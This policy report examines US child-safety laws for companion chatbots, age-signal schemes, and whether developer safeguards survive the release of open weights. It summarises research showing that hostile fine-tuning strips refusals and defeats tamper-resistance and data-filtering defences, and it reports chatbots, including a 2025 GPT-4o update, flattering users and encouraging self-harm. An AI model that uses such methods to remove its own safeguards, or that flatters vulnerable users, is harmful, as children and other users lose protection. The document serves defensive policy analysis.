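Virginia's bill would place far fewer duties on operators with under 500,000 monthly users. Operators at or above that number would have to look for signs of emotional dependence, show crisis information to suicidal users, and try to alert emergency services within 24 hours of learning that a user was at imminent risk of death. Smaller operators would only have to remind users that the chatbot is not human, at login, every 30 minutes and in a few other situations. Leo could ignore a message about suicide without breaking this law. Even the reminders might be unenforceable, because the bill defines a violation as a failure by a "covered entity", and only the larger operators are covered entities.

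Monthly users are a better measure than revenue or staff of how many children might be at risk. A free chatbot can be very popular while earning nothing, and two people can run a service for a million users on rented servers. A count of registered users, as in the Kentucky Legislature's bill, includes people who left years ago. But an operator that requires no sign-up may not know how many different people use its chatbot each month. Virginia's bill relies on the operator's ordinary business records, which gives such an operator little reason to keep good ones.

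Fathom, which offered to support AB 2023 if the legislature amended it, asked for tiers based on each system's risks. This would help a small firm that makes a homework helper. TechNet similarly argued that a two-hour daily limit may suit some chatbots but not an assistant that a 17-year-old uses for school. Risk-based tiers would not help Leo, whose companion for teenagers is the kind of product that worries legislators most.

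A right to correct a violation gives a company a set time to fix a problem before the state can penalise it. Virginia's consumer privacy law allows 30 days. Such a right would suit Leo's owners if they had forgotten a disclaimer, since they could add one in an afternoon. It would make little sense after a chatbot had encouraged a child to self-harm, and it would let firms put off compliance until the state wrote to them. A legislature could apply the right only to violations involving notices, reports and other paperwork.

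The $500 million threshold in Adam's Law is far above what most people would call small. An app that charges $5 a month would need about 8.3 million paying subscribers to reach it. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, uses the same figure, which the legislature raised from $100 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. There it separates a few very large AI developers from the rest, but in Adam's Law it postpones audits for nearly the whole companion chatbot industry.

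The postponement ends on 1 January 2032. After that, an operator that wants to admit children must undergo an independent audit before it first offers its chatbot to the public, which is hard on new firms because they have no users or income yet. One audit can cover several comparable chatbots, and an audit under another law can count if its scope is similar, but a firm launching its first product will rarely have an earlier audit of either kind. A two-person startup could launch for adults only and pay for an audit later if enough parents ask for a version for their children.

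## The case for putting duties on app stores, operating systems and hosts

Small operators are hard to supervise because there are so many of them. In its analysis of the bill that became Adam's Law, the California Senate Judiciary Committee mentions "thousands of knockoffs" of the leading companion chatbots. That is a loose figure, but even 100 investigations would strain an attorney general's office. Nearly all these operators depend on a much smaller group of companies. Apple and Google make the operating systems on most phones and run their app stores, and a limited number of hubs and hosts store and run the models.

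Suppose 1,000 small firms have 8,000 users each, and the average person uses four of their apps. If every firm checks ages for itself, there will be 8 million checks and 1,000 collections of age data, many of them held by firms as small as Leo's. If the phone's operating system checks each person's age once and passes the result to the apps, there will be 2 million checks, and the firms will never need to see a birth date or an identity document.

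A shared check would also remove the incentive that most state laws give firms not to ask about age, because a firm that receives an age bracket with each new user cannot claim ignorance. A store can also take down any app it carries that breaks the rules, while the state would need a separate case against each firm.

None of this replaces the operator's duties, because a phone maker never sees what Leo writes.

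### California's age signal

California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature amended it through AB 1856, which the governor signed on the same day as Adam's Law. The final text is in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026). For a 14-year-old who gets a new phone and installs Leo, the scheme works like this:

1. A parent sets up the phone, and the operating system asks for the age or birth date of its main user. Nobody has to check the answer.
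2. The operating system turns the answer into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
3. The app store requests the bracket from the operating system and passes it to app developers on request.
4. When the teenager downloads and opens Leo, the firm must request the bracket.
5. The law then treats the firm as knowing that this user is 13 to 15, even if it ignores the signal.

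The firm can disregard the signal only if it has "clear and convincing information" that the user is a different age, such as an age a parent entered when setting up the child's account. It may not share the signal with anyone for a purpose the act does not require. For phones already in use, operating systems have until 1 July 2027 to start asking for the user's age. The Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

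Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* points out that the act does not specify what a developer must do once it knows a user's age. Other laws set those duties, and for companion chatbots the main one is Adam's Law. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1043*, an early draft of the act would have required an operating system maker that also ran an app store to get a parent's consent before a child under 16 could download an app. The legislature dropped that requirement.

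MediaPost's *Newsom Signs California Age 'Assurance' Law* reports that Google and Meta backed the bill. Google's support is understandable, since asking for a birth date is much cheaper than verifying one.

The scheme is inexpensive because it accepts the birth date entered when a device is set up, but this is also its main weakness. A teenager who sets up a phone alone can enter an adult's birth date, and a firm that acts in good faith is not liable for a wrong signal. The scheme should work best for younger children, whose parents usually set up their devices.

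### Chatbots on websites

California has twice dropped plans to cover websites. AB 1043 originally included them, but its author, Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, removed them in 2025 because of technical and policy complications. She tried again with AB 1856, whose April version would have required browsers to relay the signal to any website legally required to verify ages (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 1856 (Wicks)*, 2026). TechNet objected that websites had no uniform way to comply and that the system for apps was still untested. EFF objected to the spread of age checks, but withdrew its opposition in July after the Senate struck the browser and website duties (Alajaji, *A.B. 1856*, letter for EFF, 2026).

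A signal received through an app still counts when the same user logs in to the developer's website from that device. If a teenager installs Leo's app and later logs in to Leo in the phone's browser, the firm is treated as knowing the teenager's age in both places. But a firm that offers Leo only as a website gets no signal.

Removing browsers from AB 1856 spared most websites a new duty, but it left companion websites with more intrusive ways to check users' ages. To meet the age rule in Adam's Law, their operators may have to scan faces or ask for identity documents, both of which reveal far more than an age bracket.

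The *SAFE KIDS Act*, a 2026 bill from U.S. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff, avoids this gap by putting the duty on the chatbot provider. As introduced, it would require providers of both app and website chatbots to treat every user as a child until they had verified that the user was an adult. Providers would have to use age-estimation technology, but could rely on a signal from an operating system or app store if they had no conflicting information. If two signals gave different ages, the younger age would apply.

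The federal signal would show only whether a user is 18 or over, so it could not support rules that treat a 12-year-old and a 17-year-old differently, as some in Adam's Law do. The age provisions also wouldn't require phone makers to send a signal. A provider could use one where a state law such as California's had already created it, but elsewhere would have to buy or build its own age check.

### Volunteer-built operating systems

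Lawmakers wrote AB 1043 with Apple, Google and Microsoft in mind, but its definition of an operating system provider covered anyone who develops or controls one. That included developers of Linux, a free operating system with many versions, some maintained by volunteers. EFF's *A.B. 1856* (2026), a letter opposing an earlier version of that bill, explains that most open-source systems have no central user accounts and that some collect no personal data on principle. Their maintainers often have no lawyer and little income. One project, MidnightBSD, responded to AB 1043 by excluding Californian users.

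Lawmakers limited the duties to operating systems with an account set-up feature. They also excluded from the definition of a provider anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. This exclusion survived the Senate's amendments, according to Linuxiac's *California’s Age Verification Bill Passes with Linux Exemption Intact*. How it applies to mixed products is less clear. Tom's Hardware's *California moves to exempt Linux from its upcoming age verification law* notes that SteamOS, a Linux-based system for gaming, might still be subject to the duties because it ships with a proprietary store.

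The exemption helps people who distribute operating systems, but the act has no equivalent for app developers. Whether the developer of a free chat program must request a signal depends largely on where people download it. The table is based on the act's definitions, which no court has yet interpreted.

| How Leo reaches the user | Does the act require a request for the signal? |
|---|---|
| An app from Apple's or Google's store | Yes |
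| A free program on a site that distributes many people's software | Probably, because the site fits the definition of an app store |
| A program on its author's own website | Probably not, because a site that offers only its owner's software is not a store |
| A character file that runs only inside another chat program | Probably not, because the act excludes add-ons |
| Model weights on a hub | Probably not, because weights are not an application |
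| Weights packaged with the software to run them, on a hub | Perhaps, because the package is a program that anyone can launch |

The volunteer in the second row must request a signal, but a Linux user may have none to send, because the maker of that user's operating system is exempt. The act protects developers who make a good-faith effort from liability for an erroneous signal, but doesn't mention a missing one. A court would probably be lenient, since the law requires it to consider technical limits.

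A program that falls outside the signal scheme can still be covered by Adam's Law if it makes a companion chatbot available. Its author would then have to determine users' ages without the signal, and authors in that position have the least money. A central check therefore helps most where a store and a commercial operating system already exist. Supporters can fairly answer that a rule can be worth having without covering every laptop, particularly if most children use phones.

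### App-store laws in court

Texas, Utah and Louisiana have passed stricter laws that require app stores to verify ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app.

| | California | Texas | SAFE KIDS Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who establishes age | The operating system | The app store | The chatbot provider |
| Method | Asks whoever sets up the device | A commercially reasonable method of verification | Age estimation, or a signal from an operating system or store |
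| Effect on a minor | The app developer must treat the user as a minor | Needs a parent's consent to download apps or buy things in them | The provider owes the bill's protections for children |

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, and the advocacy group Students Engaged in Advancing Texas sued over the Texas law in October 2025. In December, Judge Robert Pitman blocked it because it likely violated the First Amendment. *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect* (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026) reports that he compared the law to requiring every bookstore to check each customer's age at the door and get a parent's consent before a teenager could enter. Pitman applied strict scrutiny, a test few laws pass, which requires a state to show that no less restrictive law would achieve a compelling goal.

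The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let Texas enforce the law during the appeal, at first without giving reasons. The law professor Eric Goldman, who opposes online age checks in general, objects in *Fifth Circuit Keeps Doing Fifth Circuit Things* (2026) that an unexplained order is almost impossible to appeal. The court gave its reasons on 4 June, in an order FindLaw published as *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton*. The judges found that the law regulates, at most, commercial speech, meaning speech that proposes a sale. A restriction on such speech need only reasonably fit an important goal. The judges thought Texas would probably meet that test, and they called the burden on stores and developers minimal. On 6 July the Supreme Court declined to intervene, without comment.

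The order is a prediction about the appeal, not a final judgment, and it does not bind courts in California. Still, if its reasoning holds, California's law should be easier to defend than Texas's because it does not require proof of age or a parent's permission.

The judges reasoned that downloading a free app is a commercial transaction because users pay with their data. By that reasoning, a volunteer who gives away a chat program that collects no data is not selling anything. If a state extended an app-store law to code-sharing sites or model hubs, such a volunteer would have a stronger First Amendment argument than Apple has.

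### Privacy objections and replies

EFF still considers AB 1043 unconstitutional. EFF (2026) predicts in a July post that the threat of fines will push operating systems and stores to check identity documents or scan faces, although the law only tells them to ask users their age. The act makes this less likely by shielding providers that make a good-faith effort from liability for a wrong age signal. But good faith depends on "available technology", and as age checks become cheaper, a cautious company may decide that asking is no longer enough.

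The amended act does not require stores to block young people from lawful services, contrary to another claim in the post. Developers are more likely to do the blocking, since a firm that learns a user's age can easily decide to exclude minors. The Motion Picture Association asked that developers be allowed to tell stores to refuse downloads by minors. The Assembly committee rejected this, fearing that any company wishing to avoid the rules for children would use it. Adam's Law gives companion chatbots a similar way to avoid rules for children.

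Another objection, raised by EFF, is that low-income families may share one tablet. The act shields companies from liability when someone other than the main user picks up the device, but it does nothing for a child who opens Leo on a parent's tablet.

Privacy advocates and supporters of the signal both consider it dangerous to send identity documents to dozens of apps, and the Assembly committee gave that danger as a reason for the signal. A company that already knows the phone's owner learns little more from an age bracket. The remaining disagreement is about principle, because EFF holds that nobody should have to state an age to use the internet.

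### Model hubs and hosting companies

The age-signal laws involve hubs and hosts very little, and the chatbot laws barely mention them. A hub could argue that Nebraska's exemption for app stores also covers it because it does the same job. A prosecutor could answer that the legislature listed the exempt businesses and left hubs out. The dispute matters mainly for demos that run on the hub's own pages.

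The companies' own rules mostly concern illegal material. Hugging Face's content policy forbids sexual content involving minors, and uploaders can mark a model as not suitable for all audiences, which shows visitors a warning. Amazon's cloud service, one of the largest hosts, bans any use that promotes child sexual exploitation. These rules would cover a model built to produce abuse material, but they are poorly suited to Leo, whose likely harms to a teenager are emotional dependence or a bad answer about self-harm.

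Hugging Face has shown that it can act against a single model. In 2022 it disabled access to GPT-4chan, a version of GPT-J that a YouTuber had fine-tuned on posts from an extremist message board. Chai also started from GPT-J. Hugging Face acted because of GPT-4chan's hateful output, not harm to children, and people had already downloaded copies.

A law could require hubs to review uploads, but developers added an average of about 2,500 public model repositories a day between January and August 2026. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would occupy more than 50 people full time. Reviewing only popular files would avoid most of that work but would miss Leo, because the firm needs to download its model only once to serve 8,000 users. A duty to respond to complaints would take much less work, and it would let a parent or state investigator get a character built to flirt with teenagers taken down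 without first finding its author.

Hosts are better placed than hubs because they can see how heavily a customer uses a model and can stop the service immediately. A modest duty would require hosts to ask each customer whether it offers a chatbot to the public and whether minors may use it, and to suspend customers that ignore a regulator's order. Requiring hosts to read the conversations would be a much larger step. Leo's host would have to monitor 7,500 adults to protect 500 minors, and would become another company holding users' private messages.

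A duty on hosts would have to apply to all of them, since a firm can easily switch from one to another. Even then, a firm could move to a host abroad or buy its own hardware. The time and money this takes may be enough to stop a careless operator but probably not a determined one.

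## Whether safeguards can survive the release of model weights

Anyone with modest skills and a small budget can remove ordinary safety training from open weights. A child-safety duty on model developers therefore makes sense only if something they do before release can still protect children after others have altered the model.

Ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to decline some requests, is fragile because it comes after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns from an enormous body of text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes safety training as a wrapper around abilities that the model keeps. To address this, developers have tried keeping harmful material out of the pretraining text, making refusals harder to undo, and using licences or staged release to control who gets the weights and when.

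Whether safeguards survive depends largely on who alters the model. Someone who wants a chatbot that flirts with teenagers will try to remove its protections, while Leo's owners, who only want a wisecracking pilot, might weaken them by accident. Most experiments test a defence against a determined attacker, but many small deployers are probably more like Leo's owners.

### Keeping harmful material out of the training text

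In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build a model that had never learned the biology most useful for making weapons. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, the group whose earlier model Chai had fine-tuned. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens.

Their filter had two stages. A program first approved every document that contained fewer than two terms from a specialist list, which was about 92% of the total, and flagged the rest. A small classifier, meaning a model trained to sort text, could then read the flagged documents and approve the harmless ones. To be cautious, the team dropped every flagged document for the main phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

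The filtered models scored no better than chance on one test of weapons-related biology, and their general abilities did not suffer. The team then fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps (small updates to the weights). The filtered models still had much less of this knowledge than an unfiltered one, and they resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid those other safeguards but did not bring back the missing biology knowledge in the filtered models. The Wikipedia result matters more for a firm like Leo's, which would fine-tune for harmless reasons.

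Filtering offers limited protection. The attack took only 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many. They expect the shortage of good text to be the bigger obstacle, since other researchers spent over $200,000 making the biology dataset they used and its tests. Filtering also doesn't help when someone gives the model the missing information. The filtered models answered biology questions well when given a passage that contained the answer.

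Later work has made filtering more precise. Models can learn from fragments, as GPT-2, an early language model, did when it picked up some French from stray phrases in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. With token filtering, the largest model reached only the medical ability that an unfiltered model would reach with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were removed. The token-filtered model did no better than chance on medical exam questions, while its scores in other subjects barely changed.

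*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it added one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text from the removed documents. The largest model, with about a billion parameters, then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, about 20 times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. The advantage grew with the size of the model. But two million tokens is only about 1.5 million words, or some fifteen novels.

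Filtering alone failed after 100,000 tokens in this experiment but withstood 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The two teams measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi recorded when a small model could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model of the same size, which is probably an easy test to pass. O'Brien and colleagues recorded whether a larger model could answer specialist questions. A developer's claim that its model resists fine-tuning therefore means little unless the developer explains what it counts as recovery.

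Filtering can also fail. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers from universities, companies and government, reports that one attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model family, was ineffective. The review adds that it is hard to explain why some attempts work and others don't, because developers often do not disclose how much data they removed.

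### Making refusals harder to undo

Tamper-resistant training is meant to protect a model that already has the unwanted ability. In one version, the developer repeatedly simulates a hostile fine-tuning attempt and adjusts the weights so the attempt achieves less. In another, called circuit breaking, the developer trains the model so that harmful requests produce scrambled internal activity instead of the pattern that would lead to an answer. Neither method requires training a model from scratch, so a small team that publishes an altered version of someone else's model could also use them.

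Researchers who develop safeguards for open-weight models often report that their methods withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. According to Casper and colleagues, the best withstand only several hundred steps when other researchers test them.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with built-in defences, under the same conditions. It used nine kinds of attack on each model and searched for the settings that made each attack most effective. A score from 0 to 1 measured how fully a model complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers were. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its general ability. Every model scored above 0.74 under the most effective attack against it.

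The team then added seven published defences to three models. Four of the defences barely changed the average score on the two models trained to follow instructions. Two others severely damaged the general ability of Meta's Llama models, which still gave harmful answers after an attack. The last, called TAR, lowered the average score on one model from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two. These tests covered refusals of harmful requests in general, not conversations with children. Most of the models were small, though early trials on two larger ones gave similar results.

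The defences did better against milder changes. In one test, the fine-tuning lasted at most 64 steps and only 2% of the examples were harmful. With its settings tuned, a defence called Booster cut the score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07, but it cut a Llama model's score only from 0.56 to 0.41. Leo's owners might collect pilot dialogue from the internet without reading all of it, which would make their fine-tuning more like this test than a deliberate attack. Fine-tuning weakened refusals in the study even when all the examples were harmless. After such fine-tuning, one defended model averaged 0.26, somewhat better than the 0.35 of its undefended original.

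Tamper-resistant training might therefore prevent some accidents, if developers can find a defence that works on their own model and does not make it much less capable. It would not stop a company from deliberately selling romantic chatbots to teenagers.

### From weapons knowledge to conversations with children

None of these experiments concerned children. Filtering worked for biology and medicine because knowledge of them comes from a recognisable set of documents that a developer can leave out of the training data. Most problems in teenagers' conversations with chatbots do not depend on that kind of knowledge.

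O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that filtering can suppress precise knowledge but not propensities, such as a tendency to insult people or go along with harmful requests. Their evidence comes from testing another team's models, which were trained on data filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text and did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in a technical update to the *International AI Safety Report*, likewise judge that filtering may work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text.

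Romantic role-play is one of the propensities. A chatbot that tells a user it has missed her all day uses words found in novels, songs and letters. The same sentence may be harmless to an adult but harmful to a thirteen-year-old, and the user's age cannot be determined from the training text. Removing every expression of affection from the training data would also leave the model unable to help with an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*.

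Self-harm poses a further problem because a chatbot must recognise despair to respond well to it. Work on toxic language suggests that filtering training data can damage this kind of recognition. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that models trained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic language but were the worst at identifying it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that models trained on some toxic text produced more of it at first but were easier to correct with later training. Too much toxic text seemed to reverse the benefit.

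The results for medicine were the opposite of those for toxic language. When Rathi and Radford taught their models to refuse medical questions, the filtered models learned this better than the unfiltered one. Perhaps a model can recognise a medical question while knowing little medicine, whereas a teenager's hint that she wants to die may contain no telltale words. If so, self-harm would follow the same pattern as toxic language, but confirming this would require an experiment on crisis conversations.

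Applied to the kinds of behaviour that the state laws address, the distinction between knowledge and propensity suggests the following.

| What the chatbot does | What it draws on | What filtering the training text might achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a child specific facts about something dangerous | Precise knowledge from a limited set of documents | Perhaps a good deal, unless someone supplies the facts in the conversation |
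| Writes sexually explicit scenes | Material concentrated in adult fiction and on adult websites | Less explicit writing, until someone fine-tunes the model on adult fiction |
| Acts as a teenager's girlfriend or boyfriend | The ordinary language of affection | Very little |
| Flatters a lonely child and discourages other friendships | Ordinary conversation | Very little |
| Agrees with a child who talks about self-harm | Sympathy and agreement at the wrong moment | Very little, and it might make warning signs harder to recognise |

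Of the typical companion-app harms, explicit sexual writing is the most promising target for filtering training data. Developers can identify many of its sources, and Casper and colleagues note that they commonly block websites with a lot of adult content, though without any shared standard. But an operator can restore the filtered ability more easily than a would-be weapons maker can. O'Brien and colleagues hope that a shortage of text will slow attackers in biology, whereas erotic fiction is plentiful and free to collect.

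Operators may not even need to fine-tune. The filtered biology models could use information supplied in their prompts, so a model trained on little romance could probably still play a devoted girlfriend if the system prompt described her and included samples of how she talks.

### Image models and combined concepts

Image generators pose a different problem, because a developer can remove every illegal picture from the training data and still end up with a model that can produce one. An image generator learns many visual features separately, such as shapes, colours, clothes and ages, and can combine them in new ways. For example, it can draw a giraffe in a dinner jacket without having seen one. For the same reason, a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography might be able to combine the two.

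*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) found, using simple artificial images, that a model's ability to combine concepts depends heavily on how often each concept appears in the training data. In *Position*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and the child-safety organisation Thorn, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) trained models on separate photographs of people with blonde hair and people wearing glasses. Once there were enough photographs of each, the models could produce blonde people wearing glasses, even though the training data contained no pictures of that combination.

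Child-safety groups advise developers to keep pictures of children separate from adult sexual material in training data, for example by removing the pictures of children from any dataset that contains both. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow this advice.

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested how much filtering images of children out of training data would achieve. They first compared more than 20 automatic ways of detecting children in images and captions. The best found 94% of the images of children, which would still leave millions in the datasets of billions of images that developers commonly use. It also wrongly flagged 35% of the images that showed no child.

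The team then trained image models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. Producing abuse imagery would be illegal and unethical, so they used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses, and asked people to judge the results. Filtering made the substitute harder to produce and made the children look several years older, but at most a dozen attempts were still enough to succeed with high probability. After fine-tuning, the filtered models needed about as many attempts as the unfiltered ones. Fine-tuning could bring the concept back even after perfect filtering.

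Creţu and colleagues conclude that current methods of filtering children out of training data offer limited protection for closed models and none for open-weight ones. Filtering also made the models worse at drawing playgrounds and at showing young women when asked for a "woman" or a "mother". The researchers used glasses as an imperfect substitute for nudity and tested models smaller than commercial ones, but they expect filtering to be less effective on larger datasets, because more pictures of children would slip through.

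A developer could remove more from the training data. One earlier team took every person out of its training images and could not get the model to draw people. This is effective, but it leaves a model of little commercial use. Removing adult material instead has had mixed results. The makers of Stable Diffusion, a popular open-weight image generator, trained version 2 without the most explicit images, but researchers later showed that it could still produce sexual content.

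Another idea is to remove only a combination of concepts. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that its method stopped a model from drawing children with guns while it could still draw children and guns separately. But Kale and colleagues warn that people can get around such methods with carefully chosen requests, and that the methods don't guarantee the concept is gone. They also note that developers in the United States cannot legally generate abuse imagery on purpose, even to test a model, so companies either test substitutes or avoid the question.

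A company that runs a closed model can check every request and every picture. Once it releases the weights, users can disable any checks that come with them. Bengio and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated abuse imagery. This makes a strong case for laws aimed at people who adapt a model for abuse or distribute the adapted version.

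### Licences and staged release

A licence doesn't change the weights, so it relies on people's willingness to obey it or their fear of being caught. It can therefore deter Leo's owners, who could lose their public business, host and app-store listing over a breach. It does nothing to deter an anonymous uploader, and the allegations about military use of Meta's models suggest it may not do much to deter a determined organisation either.

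Enforcing a licence also requires showing which model a chatbot runs on. Casper and colleagues describe two kinds of research that could help. Some researchers hide a distinctive mark in the weights, and others compare two sets of weights to see whether one descends from the other. If these methods become reliable, a model hub could check whether an upload derives from a model whose licence forbids companion apps for children. Neither method would reveal whether children use the finished product, and making a hidden mark harder to notice still tends to make it easier to remove.

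In a staged release, the developer first gives a small group access, or offers the model through a paid interface, and publishes the weights only after seeing how people use it. An incident at OpenAI shows why this could matter for children. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then its main model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. As Casper and colleagues point out, it cannot do the same with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

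Flattery and emotional dependence show up over many conversations, so a period of monitored use is more likely to reveal them than a short lab test. A closed stage could also include customers who fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, which would show the developer what firms like Leo's are likely to do with it. Gomes points out that closed models are also vulnerable to fine-tuning when the developer sells it as a service, but the developer can at least stop providing that service.

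No experiment measures how many harms staged release prevents, and some of its benefits end when the weights are released. The developer can fix the problems it has found, but not those that other people add later. Some researchers are looking for alternatives to full release, such as keeping part of the model on the developer's servers. However, attackers have reconstructed small missing parts, and the constant traffic between the user's computer and the server slows the model down.

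Özcan and colleagues propose that developers take each step towards openness only with evidence that the model is safe enough for it. They found no widely adopted standard for judging this, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Some companies have written their own frameworks, but Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against its framework.

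### What a reasonable developer could do today

No developer can promise that its safeguards will survive the release of model weights. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. A law that demanded permanent protection would therefore in effect ban open weights. A duty of reasonable care would instead require precautions whose benefits justify their burdens, and a few existing precautions already meet that standard.

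Testing is the clearest step. A developer that tests its model in simulated conversations with teenagers could then fine-tune it into a few typical characters and repeat the conversations before release. The second round would show whether the protections survive the kind of change Leo's owners would make. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer has reported testing hostile fine-tuning before release, so this is not yet normal practice. But Hossain and colleagues have published their testing tools for free, and a company that can afford to train a leading model can afford to use them.

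A reasonable developer would also publish the results, including the failures, in terms a two-person firm can use. If the developer warned that the model's refusals weaken after fine-tuning, Leo's owners would know to test again and run their own filter. The developer could also release a filter with the weights, although whoever runs the model can switch it off.

The standard for training data should differ between images and text. Developers of image models should remove known abuse imagery and keep pictures of children apart from adult sexual material, even though the evidence suggests that this makes misuse harder without preventing it. The harm is grave enough to justify an imperfect precaution. Filtering text takes few resources, but it hasn't been shown to protect children from most of the harms in the state laws, and it might make a model worse at detecting a crisis. Requiring developers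 to disclose what they filtered would be easier to defend than requiring them to filter out romance. Kale and colleagues propose such a disclosure rule for abuse imagery.

Requiring tamper-resistant training would be premature. The defences in *TamperBench* were unreliable, and some ruined the model. Suppression during pretraining looks more promising, but Glarou and Jaggi have tested it only on medicine and on models of up to about a billion parameters. A court might reasonably expect more of a model released in 2029 than of one released today.

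The standard would also have to depend on what a developer controls. Only the company that pretrains a model can choose its original training text. Staged release makes more sense for Alibaba than for a student with a small experimental model. A hobbyist who publishes a fine-tuned character can still choose suitable training examples, repeat the safety tests and explain what changed. Technical difficulty does not excuse training the character to flirt with teenagers.

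Even a careless developer might escape liability if its carelessness made no difference. Suppose a family suing under the AI LEAD Act argues that the developer should have filtered sexual role-play out of the base model's training text. If Leo's owners had only added a system prompt, a court might accept that the filtered model would have behaved better. If they had fine-tuned Leo on thousands of romantic chats, the developer could argue that the filtered model would have ended up much the same. This defense would be weaker against a claim that the developer failed to warn if the owners were merely careless, because they might have heeded a warning.

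## What a small deployer can do with a model it did not train

Leo's owners can't count on their base model's safety training, which their fine-tuning may have weakened. But they control the app around the model, and they can use it to carry out most of the duties in the state laws. The table sorts the main duties in Adam's Law and Nebraska's LB 525, using the enacted texts from GovBuddy and the Nebraska Legislature.

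| Duty toward minors | Adam's Law | Nebraska | Who can carry it out | How much it depends on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say that Leo is an AI | Yes, repeated in long sessions | Yes, as a permanent label or at least every three hours | The firm | Not at all |
| Usage or break reminders | Yes, plus time limits | No | The firm | Not at all |
| Crisis referral | Yes | Yes | The firm, usually with a guard model | Little |
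| Memory off by default | Yes | No | The firm | Not at all |
| Parental controls | Yes | Account tools, for some parents | The firm | Not at all |
| Age determination | Yes, unless every user gets the child protections | No | The firm, with an age signal or a paid checking service | Not at all |
| Content limits | 14 kinds of behaviour | Sexual content, simulated romance and dependence, claims to be human | The firm, with help from the model's developer before release | A great deal |
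| Risk assessment | Yes | No | The firm, with public tests | Somewhat, because it measures how the model behaves |
| Independent audit | Yes, from 2032 for smaller firms | No | An outside auditor | Little |

### Building the app around the model

The AI notice and the reminders are the easiest duties to meet. Leo's owners can put a permanent notice at the top of the chat window and show the reminders on a timer. They shouldn't rely on Leo to display either, since a language model may stop following an instruction during a long conversation. The time limits also need a timer, which the owners should keep on their server so that a child can't reset it by reinstalling the app.

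Switching off memory is simple. A language model keeps nothing between messages, so the app sends it the whole conversation each time the user writes. Leo seems to remember last week only if the app also sends old messages or a summary of them, which it would leave out for a child.

Parental controls take more work. The firm must let a parent link an account to the child's, change the default settings and, for a child under 16, switch off access. Adam's Law does not specify how to check that the person who opens a parent account is a parent, so a fourteen-year-old with a second email address could probably open one.

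For a crisis referral, the app has to detect that a user may be in danger and then show a message. The message should be fixed text that the owners check regularly. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, a test of 11 apps by a child-safety project, found that Meta AI had given a teenager with anorexia the number of a hotline that had been disconnected since 2023. Because the firm's message does not come from the model, Leo could keep it if the firm changed its base model.

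The content limits start with the system prompt. The owners can tell the model that the user is between 13 and 15, that Leo never plays a boyfriend or girlfriend, and that Leo encourages the user to talk to other people. A prompt costs almost nothing and takes effect immediately. But the model may not follow it, so the firm also needs a way to check the replies.

### Guard models and other free tools

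If a guard model flags a user's message about self-harm, the app can show the crisis text before Leo answers. If it flags one of Leo's replies, the app can withhold that reply and generate another.

Several guard models are free to download. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, that anyone may use, modify and deploy. Most guard models are trained on thousands of labelled examples to apply one fixed definition of harm. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator writes a policy in ordinary language and sends it with the text to be checked. The model returns a decision and its reasoning. Leo's owners could write a policy that flags any reply in which Leo claims to understand the user better than friends do, and reword it the same afternoon if it flagged too many replies.

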